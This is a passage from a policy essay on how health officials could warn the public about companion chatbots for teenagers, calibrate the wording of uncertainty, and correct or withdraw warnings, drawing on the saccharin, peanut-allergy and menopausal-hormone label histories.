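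Bernstein also argues that bills to "ban" companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, since a company could redesign its product and return. This description fits some bills better than others. A recalled car can go back on the road once its brakes meet the standard. But if a law forbids every chatbot that simulates companionship for minors, a company can't bring its companion back even after proving it safe, and has to make a different kind of product. A New York bill comes closer to a recall because it lists specific unsafe features, such as emotional appeals meant to create attachment.

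The evidence needed depends on the harm the regulator wants to correct. Bernstein describes three: missing safeguards, designs that foster dependence, and damage to social skills. For missing safeguards, an authentic transcript and a repeatable test may be enough. Testers can also show that a chatbot pleads with users not to leave, but they would need further evidence to show that the pleading makes users dependent. Showing damage to social skills requires comparisons over years. Bernstein writes that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness, but the best-known trial found only an association between the two.

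Requiring approval before launch would place that burden of proof on companies. They would have to show that a chatbot does not displace human relationships, which a four-week trial can't do. If regulators required several years of data from children, they would in effect ban the chatbot for those years. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that a ban would cut young people off from support that is available at any hour. The same objection applies to a long approval process, but much less to a patch that removes one dangerous reply.

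Even a software fix can harm users. Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with chatbots have reacted with great distress when companies changed the chatbots' personalities. She takes this as a reason to act before more people become attached. It is also a reason to fix only the faulty behaviour where possible.

In court, a state might find it easier to defend a recall to fix a demonstrated defect than a label about a disputed disease. Bernstein argues that courts can treat features such as flattery and simulated distress as product design instead of protected speech. She cites the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death and a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor. But a jury's verdict does not settle the constitutional question, and a rule about what a chatbot may say to a departing user is hard to separate from a rule about speech.

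### A ladder of warnings for AI

The following scale combines these rules, but no agency has adopted it. Each higher level requires stronger evidence because the warning reaches more people or imposes more on them.

| Warning | Evidence required | Who must agree | Example that would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a signal | Reason to suspect a specific harm, from a report that someone has checked | Two reviewers, one from outside the office | Three clinics report delusions in patients after long conversations with the same chatbot |
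| Product-specific alert | A serious failure in a named version, confirmed by authentic records or a second team of testers, and a step users can take | The office's technical staff and an independent tester | Two teams find that a chatbot for teenagers fails to send the suicide alerts its maker promised parents |
| General advisory | Reasonable evidence of a causal association in the group addressed, from more than one kind of study, and an estimate of what the advice will do | Most members of an outside panel, then the head of the office | A randomised trial and a two-year study both find that late-night chatbot use worsens teenagers' sleep |
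| Compelled warning | An undisputed fact about the product, or evidence sufficient to infer that ordinary use causes harm, and in either case a trial showing that the label helps | An independent scientific body, then the legislature | A notice that the FDA has not authorised a chatbot for mental health care, if a trial shows that it helps users choose suitable care |

The threshold for a notice of a signal would be the EU's "reason to suspect". To collect evidence, the office would send the notice to clinicians, researchers and companies and ask for similar cases. The notice would not advise families to change anything. Reports from three clinics are weak evidence, but asking for more would do little harm if the suspicion were wrong. If the signal concerned help with a biological weapon, the office could send the notice to regulators in confidence.

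The product-specific alert follows CISA's three conditions: a clearly identified product, proof of the problem and a way to address it. Unlike CISA, the office would accept a repeatable test as proof, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The company should see the draft and have a few days to correct factual errors or release a fix, but it should not be able to block the alert. The same evidence would often justify asking for a recall by software update. If the company fixed the fault before publication, the office could still tell parents which version had failed and when.

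For a general advisory, the drug-label test is a sensible minimum because it requires more than an association but less than certainty. Advice that burdens families more, such as telling teenagers to stop confiding in chatbots, would need stronger evidence. The estimate of the advice's effects has the same purpose as the Task Force's I statement. If the panel can't tell whether the advice would help, the office should publish what it knows about the danger and leave out the recommendation.

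Before officials compel a claim about harm, the evidence for it must earn the top grade on the smoking scale. The claim must also concern ordinary use, so an IARC-style hazard grade would not be enough. Officials can more easily require a plain fact about the product. The FDA notice in the table, for example, would not depend on settling whether chatbots cause depression.

The table works badly for disasters that have not happened. Nobody can spend two years studying an AI-made pandemic before the first one occurs, so an office that followed the table literally could not issue a general advisory beforehand. Warnings about such disasters need a separate standard, and should recommend only precautions that are worth taking even if the disaster never happens, such as keeping hospital backups offline.

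Fast product changes weaken the middle levels of evidence, because a company may replace a model before a second team has repeated a test or a long trial has ended. Officials could accept older studies of a feature that the new model keeps, such as memory of past conversations, but they would have to argue that it still works the same way. They also can't assume that only products sold as companions matter. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services found the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots of little use for policy, because people confide in both.

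The rules about who must agree are untested judgements. Two reviewers might be too few to stop a careless notice, and the outcome of a panel's majority vote depends on who chose its members. The top rung's requirement for broad agreement also reflects American free speech law. A country with weaker limits on compelled speech could require labels sooner, but it would have less protection against mistaken ones.

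People may not notice the difference between levels of warning. A newspaper could turn the notice from three clinics into a headline that officials fear a chatbot is driving children mad, and few readers would learn that the office had only asked doctors for reports. Before publishing, officials can test for this by showing a draft notice and a draft advisory to different groups of parents and asking each group what it would do.

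## Wording the uncertainty

Most parents will learn of a warning from a headline or a quoted sentence, so officials can misrepresent a careful judgement about the evidence by choosing the wrong verb. The Surgeon General's two advisories on young people and screens each sum up the evidence in a sentence, and those sentences make very different claims.

### "Sufficiently safe" and "sufficient evidence"

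In 2023, the U.S. Surgeon General wrote that there was not yet "enough evidence to determine if social media is sufficiently safe" for children and adolescents. This is a claim about what researchers know, and it would be true whether social media were very harmful or harmless but not yet proven so. The office put the burden of proof on companies but asked only for "rigorous evidence and independent evaluation". It didn't define "sufficiently", so a company could not tell how much safety it had to demonstrate.

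In 2026, the U.S. Surgeon General's office wrote that the evidence as a whole gave "sufficient evidence of potential harms" for the country to take concrete steps. Evidence of a potential harm shows only that the harm could happen, and almost any product that children use would meet that test. The phrase sounds like a finding of harm, but by including "potential", the office avoided most of the burden of proof that such a finding would carry.

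One way to compare the sentences is to ask what finding would make each false. Several large, well-designed studies that found no harm would disprove the 2023 sentence. It is hard to think of a study that would disprove the 2026 sentence, because a harm can still be called potential after ten trials find no evidence of it. The 2023 wording is therefore better, although parents can't learn from it how likely harm is.

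The 2026 advisory's glossary also defines harmful internet and media use as excessive or compulsive use "leading to physical, mental, social, and/or emotional impairment". The office reports that studies have associated harmful screen use with poorer mental health. If use counts as harmful only when it has impaired a child, the association is partly true by definition, like an association between accidents and "driving that leads to accidents". The studies behind the claim used their own measures, so the finding may still be informative. But parents can't learn from this wording which habits to worry about.

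### What the press made of the advisories

The strongest claim in the 2023 advisory was that there were "ample indicators" that social media "can also have a profound risk of harm" to young people's mental health. Journalists shortened it in different ways. *Social media poses 'profound risk' to kids' mental health, surgeon general warns* (Blasi, 2023) dropped "can". *Social media could have a 'profound risk' on kids and teens* (Caturano, 2023) kept the caution but applied the warning to "excessive" use, a limit not in the original sentence.

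The strongest wording was in the headline of Fox Business' *US surgeon general issues major advisory*, which described social media as "feeding" a national youth mental health crisis. Murthy's own statement that week also pointed to a causal link, and was less cautious than the advisory's text. Popular Science's *US Surgeon General warns of a 'profound risk of harm' for kids* quotes him as "concerned that social media is an important driver" of the crisis.

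Some of the confusion came from placing two accurate figures side by side. The U.S. Surgeon General wrote in the advisory's executive summary that teenagers who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health, and called this deeply concerning because teenagers average 3.5 hours. *'Take action and protect our kids'* (Meyer, 2023) put the same two figures in one sentence. A reader would probably conclude that the typical American teenager faces double the risk. But one in seven of the pupils surveyed spent seven hours or more, which raises the average, so the typical pupil may have spent less than three hours.

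The same drift happened after the 2026 advisory. That July, *Too much screen time may trigger lasting brain delays* (Quill, 2026) reported that Haridopolos, by then interim Surgeon General, had said screen time can trigger neurocognitive delays in children. The advisory she had helped to lead was more careful, reporting that heavier early screen exposure was associated with differences in social communication but that current evidence "does not establish a causal relationship".

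These examples show what journalists wrote, not what parents believed, but they suggest a simple check. Before publishing a warning, officials can delete every cautious word from the main sentence and see whether the rest is still true. "Social media can have a profound risk of harm" fails this check, while "Nobody has shown whether this chatbot is safe for children" has no cautious words to delete.

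### "Linked to", "can" and "profound risk"

Unlike "associated with", "linked to" has no precise meaning. In the 2023 advisory, the U.S. Surgeon General wrote that excessive social media use "has been linked to sleep problems", referring to statistics about groups of teenagers. Two pages earlier, the advisory uses the same words to connect childhood deaths with content about suicide and self-harm, referring to individual tragedies. The GAO also uses the phrase in this second way when it writes that chatbots "were linked to individuals harming themselves". A parent can't tell whether "linked to" means a pattern among thousands of people, a coroner's finding or an accusation. Officials should replace it with whichever they mean.

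"May be associated with" expresses doubt about the wrong thing. The 2023 advisory includes the claim that frequent social media use "may be associated with distinct changes in the developing brain". Researchers know whether they observed an association in their data, but they usually don't know whether social media caused it or whether the same pattern would appear in other teenagers. An official could write, "In one study, frequent users' brains developed differently, and we don't know whether social media was the reason."

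A single case is enough to make a claim with "can" true, so the word suits a product failure that a transcript proves. "Chatbots can make teenagers depressed" is much less useful, because it would be true even if this happened to only one teenager in a million.

"Profound risk" combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A one-in-a-million chance of death and a one-in-three chance of losing an hour's sleep are very different dangers, but a writer could call either profound. "Profound" doesn't seem to have been a formal grade, since the same advisory's executive summary refers only to "the risk of harm". Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski criticise similar phrases in the psychologists' 2024 document, such as "substantial data" and "significant negative effects". They suggest that an editor review each draft specifically for overclaiming.

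### Scales with fixed meanings

Some organisations avoid these problems with calibrated language, in which each term for likelihood or confidence has a fixed, published meaning. The best-known system belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its rules. US intelligence analysts have a separate scale, in directive ICD 203.

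| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC) or almost certain (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC) or roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) or almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

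An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A health office could adopt either scale, but it would have to tell readers which one.

The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, in five steps from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is not a probability. It depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how far experts agree (low, medium or high). Someone who tosses an ordinary coin can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. A reviewer who has seen no good studies of a chatbot might also put the chance of harm at 50%, but with very low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.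 The American directive also separates confidence from likelihood, and tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence.

The guidance is especially useful for companion chatbots because it covers effects that are poorly understood and could be positive or negative. For these, authors should assign no confidence level and instead describe the evidence, the level of agreement, and the conditions under which each result might occur. For the effect of companion chatbots on teenagers' depression, that would probably mean writing "limited evidence, low agreement" and then explaining why a chatbot might comfort one teenager and isolate another. When findings are overwhelming, authors can state them as plain facts. For example, chatbots have sometimes given dangerous replies, so a warning that they "may" do so would understate the evidence.

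Medicine has a third system, called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

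Under GRADE, the trials in which people cut down on social media would start at high certainty. A reviewer might take off one level because participants knew what they were supposed to feel, and another because nearly all of them were adults. The evidence about teenagers would then have low certainty. This means that the true effect could be quite different from the estimate, not that the effect is small or probably absent. GRADE works less well for a single dangerous transcript because it rates estimates of effects, not proof that something happened.

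Bengio and colleagues use plainer language in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, they separate harms that have strong evidence, such as scams and fraud, from matters that remain uncertain. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), they call the overall path of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain". An Australian government summary of the report lists a slowdown or plateau in AI progress before 2030 among the possibilities.

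Describing several possible futures is more honest than inventing a probability for each, but an official can't tell from "could" whether a slowdown has a 5% or a 50% chance. In a warning to parents, separating documented harms from open questions is more useful than any scale, because people can understand it without a key.

### How people read cautious language

Readers often don't interpret calibrated words as intended. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed 223 volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Their answers also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

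In 2014, Budescu and a larger team published a repeat of the study with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers again took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. In both studies, people came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". An official who defines the terms only in an appendix should expect most readers to misinterpret them.

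Mastrandrea and colleagues note evidence that readers may interpret a probability term differently when the possible consequences are more serious. A parent might take "unlikely" to mean one probability when reading about lost sleep and another when reading about suicide. They also warn that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures. A health office could write that 7 in 100 users had a problem and 93 did not.

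Officials may fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. In a 2020 paper, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

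A later pair of experiments, reported by Claudia Schneider and colleagues in 2021, was less reassuring. The researchers showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduced the spread of COVID-19. People told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less than people who saw no rating (*d* = 0.25), and thought eye protection less effective (*d* = 0.19). If trust follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 means that about 60% of those who saw no rating trusted the information more than the average person who saw the "low" rating.

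The two sets of results are compatible, because giving a range around a number admits less doubt than saying the evidence is poor. Some loss of trust is the right response to poor evidence. In Schneider's experiments, people who saw no quality rating reacted much like people told the evidence was high quality. An office that leaves out the quality of its evidence would gain unearned trust, and could lose it if a better study later contradicts the warning.

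None of these experiments tested warnings about chatbots, and they measured reactions to a single message, not trust in an agency over several years. They still give officials little reason to hide uncertainty and good reason to state it in numbers when they have the figures.

### Drafting a warning about companion chatbots

Campaigners have supplied officials with plenty of vivid language. The headline of Luscombe (2026), in *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*, is one example. Another comes from Dalia Hashad, who told the October conference on chatbots that even the companies don't understand "the psychological damage their products can cause", according to SmarterArticles. Her sentence treats the damage as a fact while saying that nobody understands it. An official in a hurry might combine such phrases into this deliberately poor warning:

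> AI companions pose a profound risk to our children and have been linked to a mental health crisis.

The official should begin by naming the product, the group and the outcome:

> Companion chatbots pose a profound risk of depression to 13- to 17-year-olds.

This version is clearer, and the clarity exposes the problem. A reviewer can now look for studies of companion chatbots, teenagers and depression, and will find that the main trials of chatbots enrolled adults and lasted only four weeks. The official has to give up the claim or find evidence for it. Separating what is known, suspected and unknown gives a version that the evidence can support:

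> We know that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies. Some experts suspect that relying on them for emotional support harms teenagers. We don't know whether companion chatbots make teenagers more or less likely to become depressed.

The warning still doesn't show how many young people it concerns. The official can take a number from RAND's survey but must describe the people and the product as the survey did. The survey covered Americans aged 12 to 21 and any AI chatbot, so "19% of teenagers use companion chatbots" would misdescribe both. The official should also write "19 in 100" instead of "up by almost half in a year", because parents couldn't tell from the increase alone how common the habit is.

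The warning should also mention the benefit these young people reported, with the survey's caveat about the quality of the advice. Teenagers who have experienced that benefit would be less likely to believe a warning that left it out.

A warning about dangerous replies should name the product and give a date. ChatGPT for Teens is not sold as a companion, but teenagers can use it as one, and Common Sense Media's tests found a specific failure that parents can act on. Finally, the official should recommend a step that makes sense whether or not chatbots cause depression, and say what evidence would change the advice. The left-hand column below gives the finished warning in the order parents would read it.

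| Finished warning | Support for each part |
|---|---|
| Don't rely on a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Call or text 988. | No chatbot has FDA authorisation for mental health care, according to the GAO. The 2026 advisory gives 988 as the number for immediate, confidential help. |
| In tests published in October 2026, ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm. We don't know how often this happens to real users. | Common Sense Media's tests, which can show a failure but not its rate |
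| In November 2025, about 19 in 100 Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked an AI chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. More than 9 in 10 of them found it at least somewhat helpful, but nobody checked the advice they got. | RAND's survey of 1,009 people |
| Some experts fear that chatbots are dangerous as a source of emotional support. We don't know whether companion chatbots make teenagers more or less likely to become depressed. | Experts' warnings in the GAO's review, and the lack of long trials in teenagers |
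| Ask your child which chatbots they use and what they talk about. If a chatbot is the only one they confide in, help them find a person they trust as well. | A judgement that this advice would do little harm if chatbots turned out to be safe |
| We will change this advice if a long study finds that teenagers who use companion chatbots do better or worse than similar teenagers who don't. | A promise that the office has to keep |

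The finished warning is far longer than the original sentence, and most newspapers will print only part of it, so the advice about a crisis comes first. If a headline writer shortens the warning to "Don't rely on chatbots in a crisis, officials say", the headline will leave out a great deal but still be true.

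## Reviewing, correcting and withdrawing a warning

The drafted chatbot warning ends with a promise to change the advice if the results of a long study justify it. Officials have to plan how to keep that promise, because warnings often stay in force long after the evidence for them has changed.

One reason old warnings stay in place is that nobody has the job of reviewing them. The post of Surgeon General fell vacant in January 2025 and stayed empty for more than a year, so nobody was clearly responsible for the 2023 advisory on social media. Withdrawing a warning can also look like an admission of error. Officials may be blamed for frightening people needlessly, or for any harm that follows the withdrawal, but they are seldom blamed for leaving an old warning in place.

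Laws and lawsuits also rely on a warning's original text. California's social media label begins with "The Surgeon General has warned", which would still be true if a later Surgeon General withdrew the warning. The state legislature would have to change the label separately.

### The saccharin label, 1977 to 2000

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused cancer in rats. The U.S. Congress's *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) blocked the ban for 18 months and instead required foods containing saccharin to carry a statement that it "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals".

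The Act blocked the ban for a limited time but set no end date for the label. It ordered studies within 15 months and allowed the health secretary to remove the label if knowledge changed. It did not require anyone to check again after those studies.

The end date did bring Congress back to the subject. The first block ran out in May 1979, and Congress renewed it more than a year late, in *Public Law 96-273* (1980). More extensions followed. Shortly before the one in *Public Law 99-46* (1985), the head of the FDA told a Senate committee that eight years of research had found no significant new dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). Congress extended the block and left the label in place for another 15 years. An expiry date can make lawmakers vote again, but it doesn't ensure that they weigh the evidence.

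Scientists' understanding of the rat tumours changed. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (2010) explains that very large doses of sodium saccharin caused deposits to form in the rats' urine. The deposits damaged the bladder, and its cells multiplied as it healed. The cancer agency IARC concluded in 1999 that this mechanism does not apply to people, whose urine is different. Studies of people had found no clear association between saccharin and bladder cancer. In 2000 the National Toxicology Program, a federal body that lists likely causes of cancer, removed saccharin from its list, and Congress repealed the label that December.

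The label had lasted partly because of its wording. Its statement that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals was true, and IARC still said so in 1999. No study of people could have made that statement false, however reassuring the results.

The final steps in withdrawing the saccharin warning were also contentious. An industry group asked the National Toxicology Program to reconsider its listing of saccharin in 1996, but the programme's advisory board voted 4–3 against delisting the next year. *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, from the consumer group CSPI, argues that there were still signs of cancer in other animal organs and in a study of people. Congress then repealed the 23-year-old label through a spending bill, a process that Packaging World's *Saccharin warning labels removed* says does not allow for hearings, and critics had no chance to question the decision in public.

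Other rules based on the same finding ended at different times. California's law automatically copied the lists of IARC and the National Toxicology Program, so the state removed saccharin within months, as OEHHA's *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* (2001) records. The federal agency that regulates alcohol labels did not end its rule until 2004, according to Packaging World's *No saccharin warnings for alcoholic beverages* (2004). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had classed discarded saccharin as hazardous waste solely because of the cancer finding. KUNC (2010) reports that companies petitioned the EPA in 2003 and that it acted in December 2010.

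An automatic link to other bodies' decisions is therefore the quickest way to spread a correction, but it also spreads mistakes. For example, California listed saccharin in 1989 because other bodies had listed it.

### The advice to delay peanuts, 2000 to 2017

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give children peanuts until age three, to try to prevent allergy. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* describes this advice as "based on expert opinion only". Some evidence soon suggested the opposite. *Complementary Feeding* cites a study in which peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among those in Israel, where babies eat peanuts early. But British and Israeli children differ in many other ways, so the study showed only an association.

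The American Academy of Pediatrics reported in 2008 that it had no convincing evidence for delaying babies' first peanuts. But it offered no new advice, according to *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* (Gupta, Bilaver and colleagues, 2020). Australian guidelines dropped the advice to delay at about the same time, but most parents there still avoided giving their babies peanuts in the first year.

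A randomised trial published in 2015 showed that eating peanuts early could prevent peanut allergy in babies at high risk. *Early introduction of food to prevent food allergy* (Rosário, 2015) reports that the trial included 640 British infants. By the age of five, 17.2% of the children who had avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3.2% of those who had eaten them regularly. New guidelines followed in Australia in 2016 and the United States in 2017. The reversal took about two years after the trial was published, but there had already been a long delay in which millions of families followed untested advice to avoid peanuts.

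Telling parents what to do worked much better than withdrawing the old advice. Koplin, Soriano and Peters (2022) report in *Real-World LEAP Implementation* that the share of Melbourne babies who ate peanut in their first year rose from 28% in 2007–2011 to 88% in 2018–2019. American doctors were slower to change. In Gupta's 2018 survey, 93% of paediatricians knew about the new guidelines, but only 29% of those followed them fully. Only 5% of the doctors who received the survey responded, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

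The old advice probably caused some allergies, but it is hard to say how many. Despite the large change in what babies ate, peanut allergy in Melbourne fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%. In the United States, diagnoses fell from 0.79% to 0.45% of children after the guidelines changed, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Both results compare one period with another, so something else may have contributed. New advice also needs monitoring. Koplin's team saw a rise in hospital visits by children who had inhaled nuts, though these remained very rare.

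### The boxed warning on menopausal hormones, 2003 to 2026

In 2002 researchers in the Women's Health Initiative, a federal research project, stopped a large trial of hormone pills early because the women taking them had more breast cancer. They stopped a second trial ahead of schedule in 2004 after finding more strokes. From 2003 the FDA put a boxed warning on all oestrogen products for menopause.

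The warning covered more than the trials had tested. The participants were 63 on average, according to the FDA (2025), while women usually start taking hormones for hot flushes between about 45 and 55. The trials tested pills, but the warning also covered low-dose vaginal creams and tablets, which release much less of the hormone into the body.

In 2016 JoAnn Manson, who helped lead the original research, and a medical society asked the FDA to remove the boxed warning from the low-dose vaginal products. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA refused two years later because no "well-controlled studies" had shown that these products were less risky than the pills. The warning was based on trials of pills, so the FDA was demanding better evidence to remove it from the vaginal products than it had needed to put it there.

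The FDA reversed itself in November 2025 under a new commissioner, Marty Makary, who had already praised hormone therapy in a book. It asked companies to remove statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning. Labels on pills and patches still carry information about heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere, and oestrogen-only versions keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. The first six products had new labels by 12 February 2026, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Drug Labeling Changes to 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026).

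Good evidence supported part of this change. Perrone (2025), in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, describes a new analysis of the trial data in which the risk of heart problems was increased for women in their 70s but not for women in their 50s. The data on women in their 60s were unclear. Manson supported removing the warning because it "scares everyone away", but said the evidence for wider health benefits was less conclusive than Makary claimed.

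The FDA also argued that too few women were using the drugs. By its figures, about 14 million American women aged 45 to 64 had moderate or severe hot flushes in 2020 (34% of 41 million), while about 2 million received a prescription. This gap doesn't measure how many women the warning deterred, because some don't want hormones or shouldn't take them, and prescriptions had already fallen sharply after the 2002 trial results, before the boxed warning existed.

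Critics objected more to the process than to the idea of a change. The FDA's standing advisory committees hear evidence in public and vote. Makary instead invited a dozen experts, who overwhelmingly favoured the drugs, to a two-hour panel in July 2025. He said formal committees were "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive", but many of his panellists consulted for drug companies or prescribed the drugs in private practice. Critics told Inside Health Policy that such panels also don't have to keep minutes or disclose members' conflicts of interest (*FDA To Proceed With ‘Expert Panels’ Amid HRT Conflict Concerns*).

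The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists welcomed the new labels, although it had told the FDA beforehand that the panel was no substitute for a committee. It had asked for separate meetings on vaginal products and on pills and patches, because their risks differ. When NPR asked for the supporting evidence, the FDA sent studies published between 1980 and 1996 and an analysis from 2004, according to Michigan Public's *FDA Commissioner on lifting warnings on hormone therapy for menopause* (2025). The older studies came out before the trials that prompted the warning, so they give little reason to drop it.

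The FDA said it had also done a comprehensive literature review. Zeldes and Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, wrote that the review did not appear to be public by late February, after the first labels had changed. Their organisation, Public Citizen, opposed the decision but was open to targeted updates. Publishing the review and holding a public meeting might have led to much the same labels for younger women and vaginal products, and would have let outsiders check whether the FDA had gone too far for everyone else.

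### What reversals do to public trust

Little research measures how a reversal affects trust. Samady, Jibrell and colleagues interviewed 49 parents in the Chicago area for *Parental Understanding and Implementation of Early Peanut Introduction* (2025). Some who remembered the old peanut advice were more sceptical of the new. One mother, who had avoided giving peanuts to a child now aged 12, was "a little bit shocked" by the change. Interviews can't show how common this is, and the high uptake in Melbourne suggests that most parents will follow reversed advice if it is clear.

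The hormone decision drew opposite predictions about its effect on trust in the FDA. Kennedy, the health secretary, said in an FDA announcement that a trustworthy system "updates its guidance as science evolves". Diana Zuckerman of the non-profit National Center for Health Research accused Makary of undermining the FDA's credibility by avoiding a scientific meeting. They may both be right, since people could welcome a correction and still distrust it because officials reached it in private. The FDA could find out by surveying women about both the correction and how officials reached it.

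### Existing ways to correct a warning

Americans can challenge federal information under the Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in the same December 2000 spending law that repealed the saccharin label. Agencies must let affected people request corrections to published information and appeal the decision, but the agency decides both the request and the appeal. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a case brought by the Salt Institute, a trade group that disputed government statements about salt and blood pressure. The court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

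Agencies have granted some requests and refused others. A single success rate would mean little, because one request may ask an agency to correct a wrong number and another to abandon its conclusion.

The Act is best suited to correcting specific errors that anyone can check. For example, HHS still repeats the 2023 advisory's "double the risk" claim on its web page and applies it to depression and anxiety, although the study behind it found a doubling only for emotional and behavioural problems together. HHS would struggle to give an honest reason for refusing to correct that claim, but it could easily refuse to delete the 2026 advisory's phrase "sufficient evidence of potential harms", because the phrase is a judgement.

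Requests also tend to come from people with money at stake. Industry petitions started both the review that cleared saccharin and the one that ended its listing as hazardous waste. Companies have a clear reason to challenge a warning that goes too far, but a teenager whom a warning fails to protect is unlikely to file a petition.

Scheduled reviews happen whether or not anyone complains. The US Preventive Services Task Force aims to revisit its recommendations about every five years. That may be often enough for advice on a screening test, but it is far too slow for warnings about a chatbot.

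Neither of the Surgeon General's advisories seems to have such a schedule. HHS's page for the 2023 advisory gives no date for reconsidering it and no list of changes. The department last reviewed the page in February 2025, a year after the National Academies published its more cautious conclusions, but the page doesn't mention them. The large Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials and the meta-analyses of 2025 and 2026 came out after that review, and the page shows no sign of an update since.

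The 2026 advisory is already becoming harder to correct. In September HHS announced a children's book, *The Magic Tablet*, that teaches the principles of the campaign built around the advisory. It also announced accredited courses on the advisory for doctors. HHS did not say in the announcement when the office will review the evidence again. If the office changes its conclusions, it will have to reach every doctor who took a course and every family with the book.

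### Why warnings about AI go out of date

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services uses the term "pacing problem" when new products arrive faster than regulation or rigorous evidence. It recommends that lawmakers review the effects of chatbot laws after passing them. Warnings also need to be reviewed, and much sooner. If a company replaces its model every four months, and officials need two months to test it and one to publish, their warning describes the current product for only a month.

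A general warning about chatbots lasts longer but can hide important changes. Suppose three equally popular chatbots each give a dangerous reply in 20% of test conversations about self-harm. A year later the rates are 2%, 20% and 38%. The average is still 20%, so a general warning would seem as accurate as before, but parents would not learn from it that one chatbot now gives dangerous replies a tenth as often and another almost twice as often.

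### A reversal plan for the chatbot warning

On the day the health office issues the chatbot warning, it should also publish its plan for correcting the warning. The numbers below are examples, and the office should adjust them to fit its own estimates of benefit and harm.

The holder of a named post, such as the head of the office's product safety team, should be responsible for the warning, with a deputy who takes over if the post falls vacant. This official should answer requests for correction within 30 days. The warning's web page should show a version number, the date and reason for every change, and the earlier wording. The official should also keep a list of schools, agencies and lawmakers who have used the text, and ask them to link to the current version instead of copying it.

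The sentence about tests of ChatGPT for Teens could expire after 90 days and the general advice after a year. The sentence about tests should expire earlier because it will always be true that the product failed tests in October 2026, even if the product has since changed, just as it was always true that saccharin had caused cancer in rats. If OpenAI releases a new version before the 90 days are up, the office should add a note that the finding concerns the old version, and test the new one within 30 days. It shouldn't delete the sentence at once, because companies could then escape any warning with a trivial update.

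Officials will sometimes miss a deadline, as Congress did with saccharin. The page should then state that the finding has expired and that nobody has retested the product. If the warning disappeared instead, parents might think the product is safe.

Review triggers would make the office look again before the expiry date.

| Subject | Finding that might weaken the warning | Finding that might strengthen it |
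|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents from ChatGPT for Teens | Two independent teams each hold 300 test conversations about self-harm, and every alert arrives | More than 5% of alerts fail after the company says it has fixed the fault |
| Depression among 13- to 17-year-olds who use companion chatbots | In a year-long study, the confidence interval lies wholly below 2 extra cases per 100 users | In such a study, the interval lies wholly above zero |
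| Effects of the warning itself | The share of distressed teenagers who tell nobody rises by 5 percentage points more where parents received the warning than where they didn't | After six months, fewer than one in ten parents who saw the warning have asked their child about chatbots |

The last row is there because the FDA didn't arrange to measure whether its antidepressant warning made doctors more watchful. An interval from 0.5 to 1.5 extra cases would meet both depression triggers, and the office should then report a small harm.

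Triggers also have to be achievable. If 15 in 100 teenagers would be depressed anyway and chatbots make no difference, a study would need about 5,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting the first depression trigger. Lowering the limit from 2 extra cases per 100 to 1 would raise the number needed to about 20,000 in each group. An office that set the lower limit might end up waiting for a study that nobody could afford to run.

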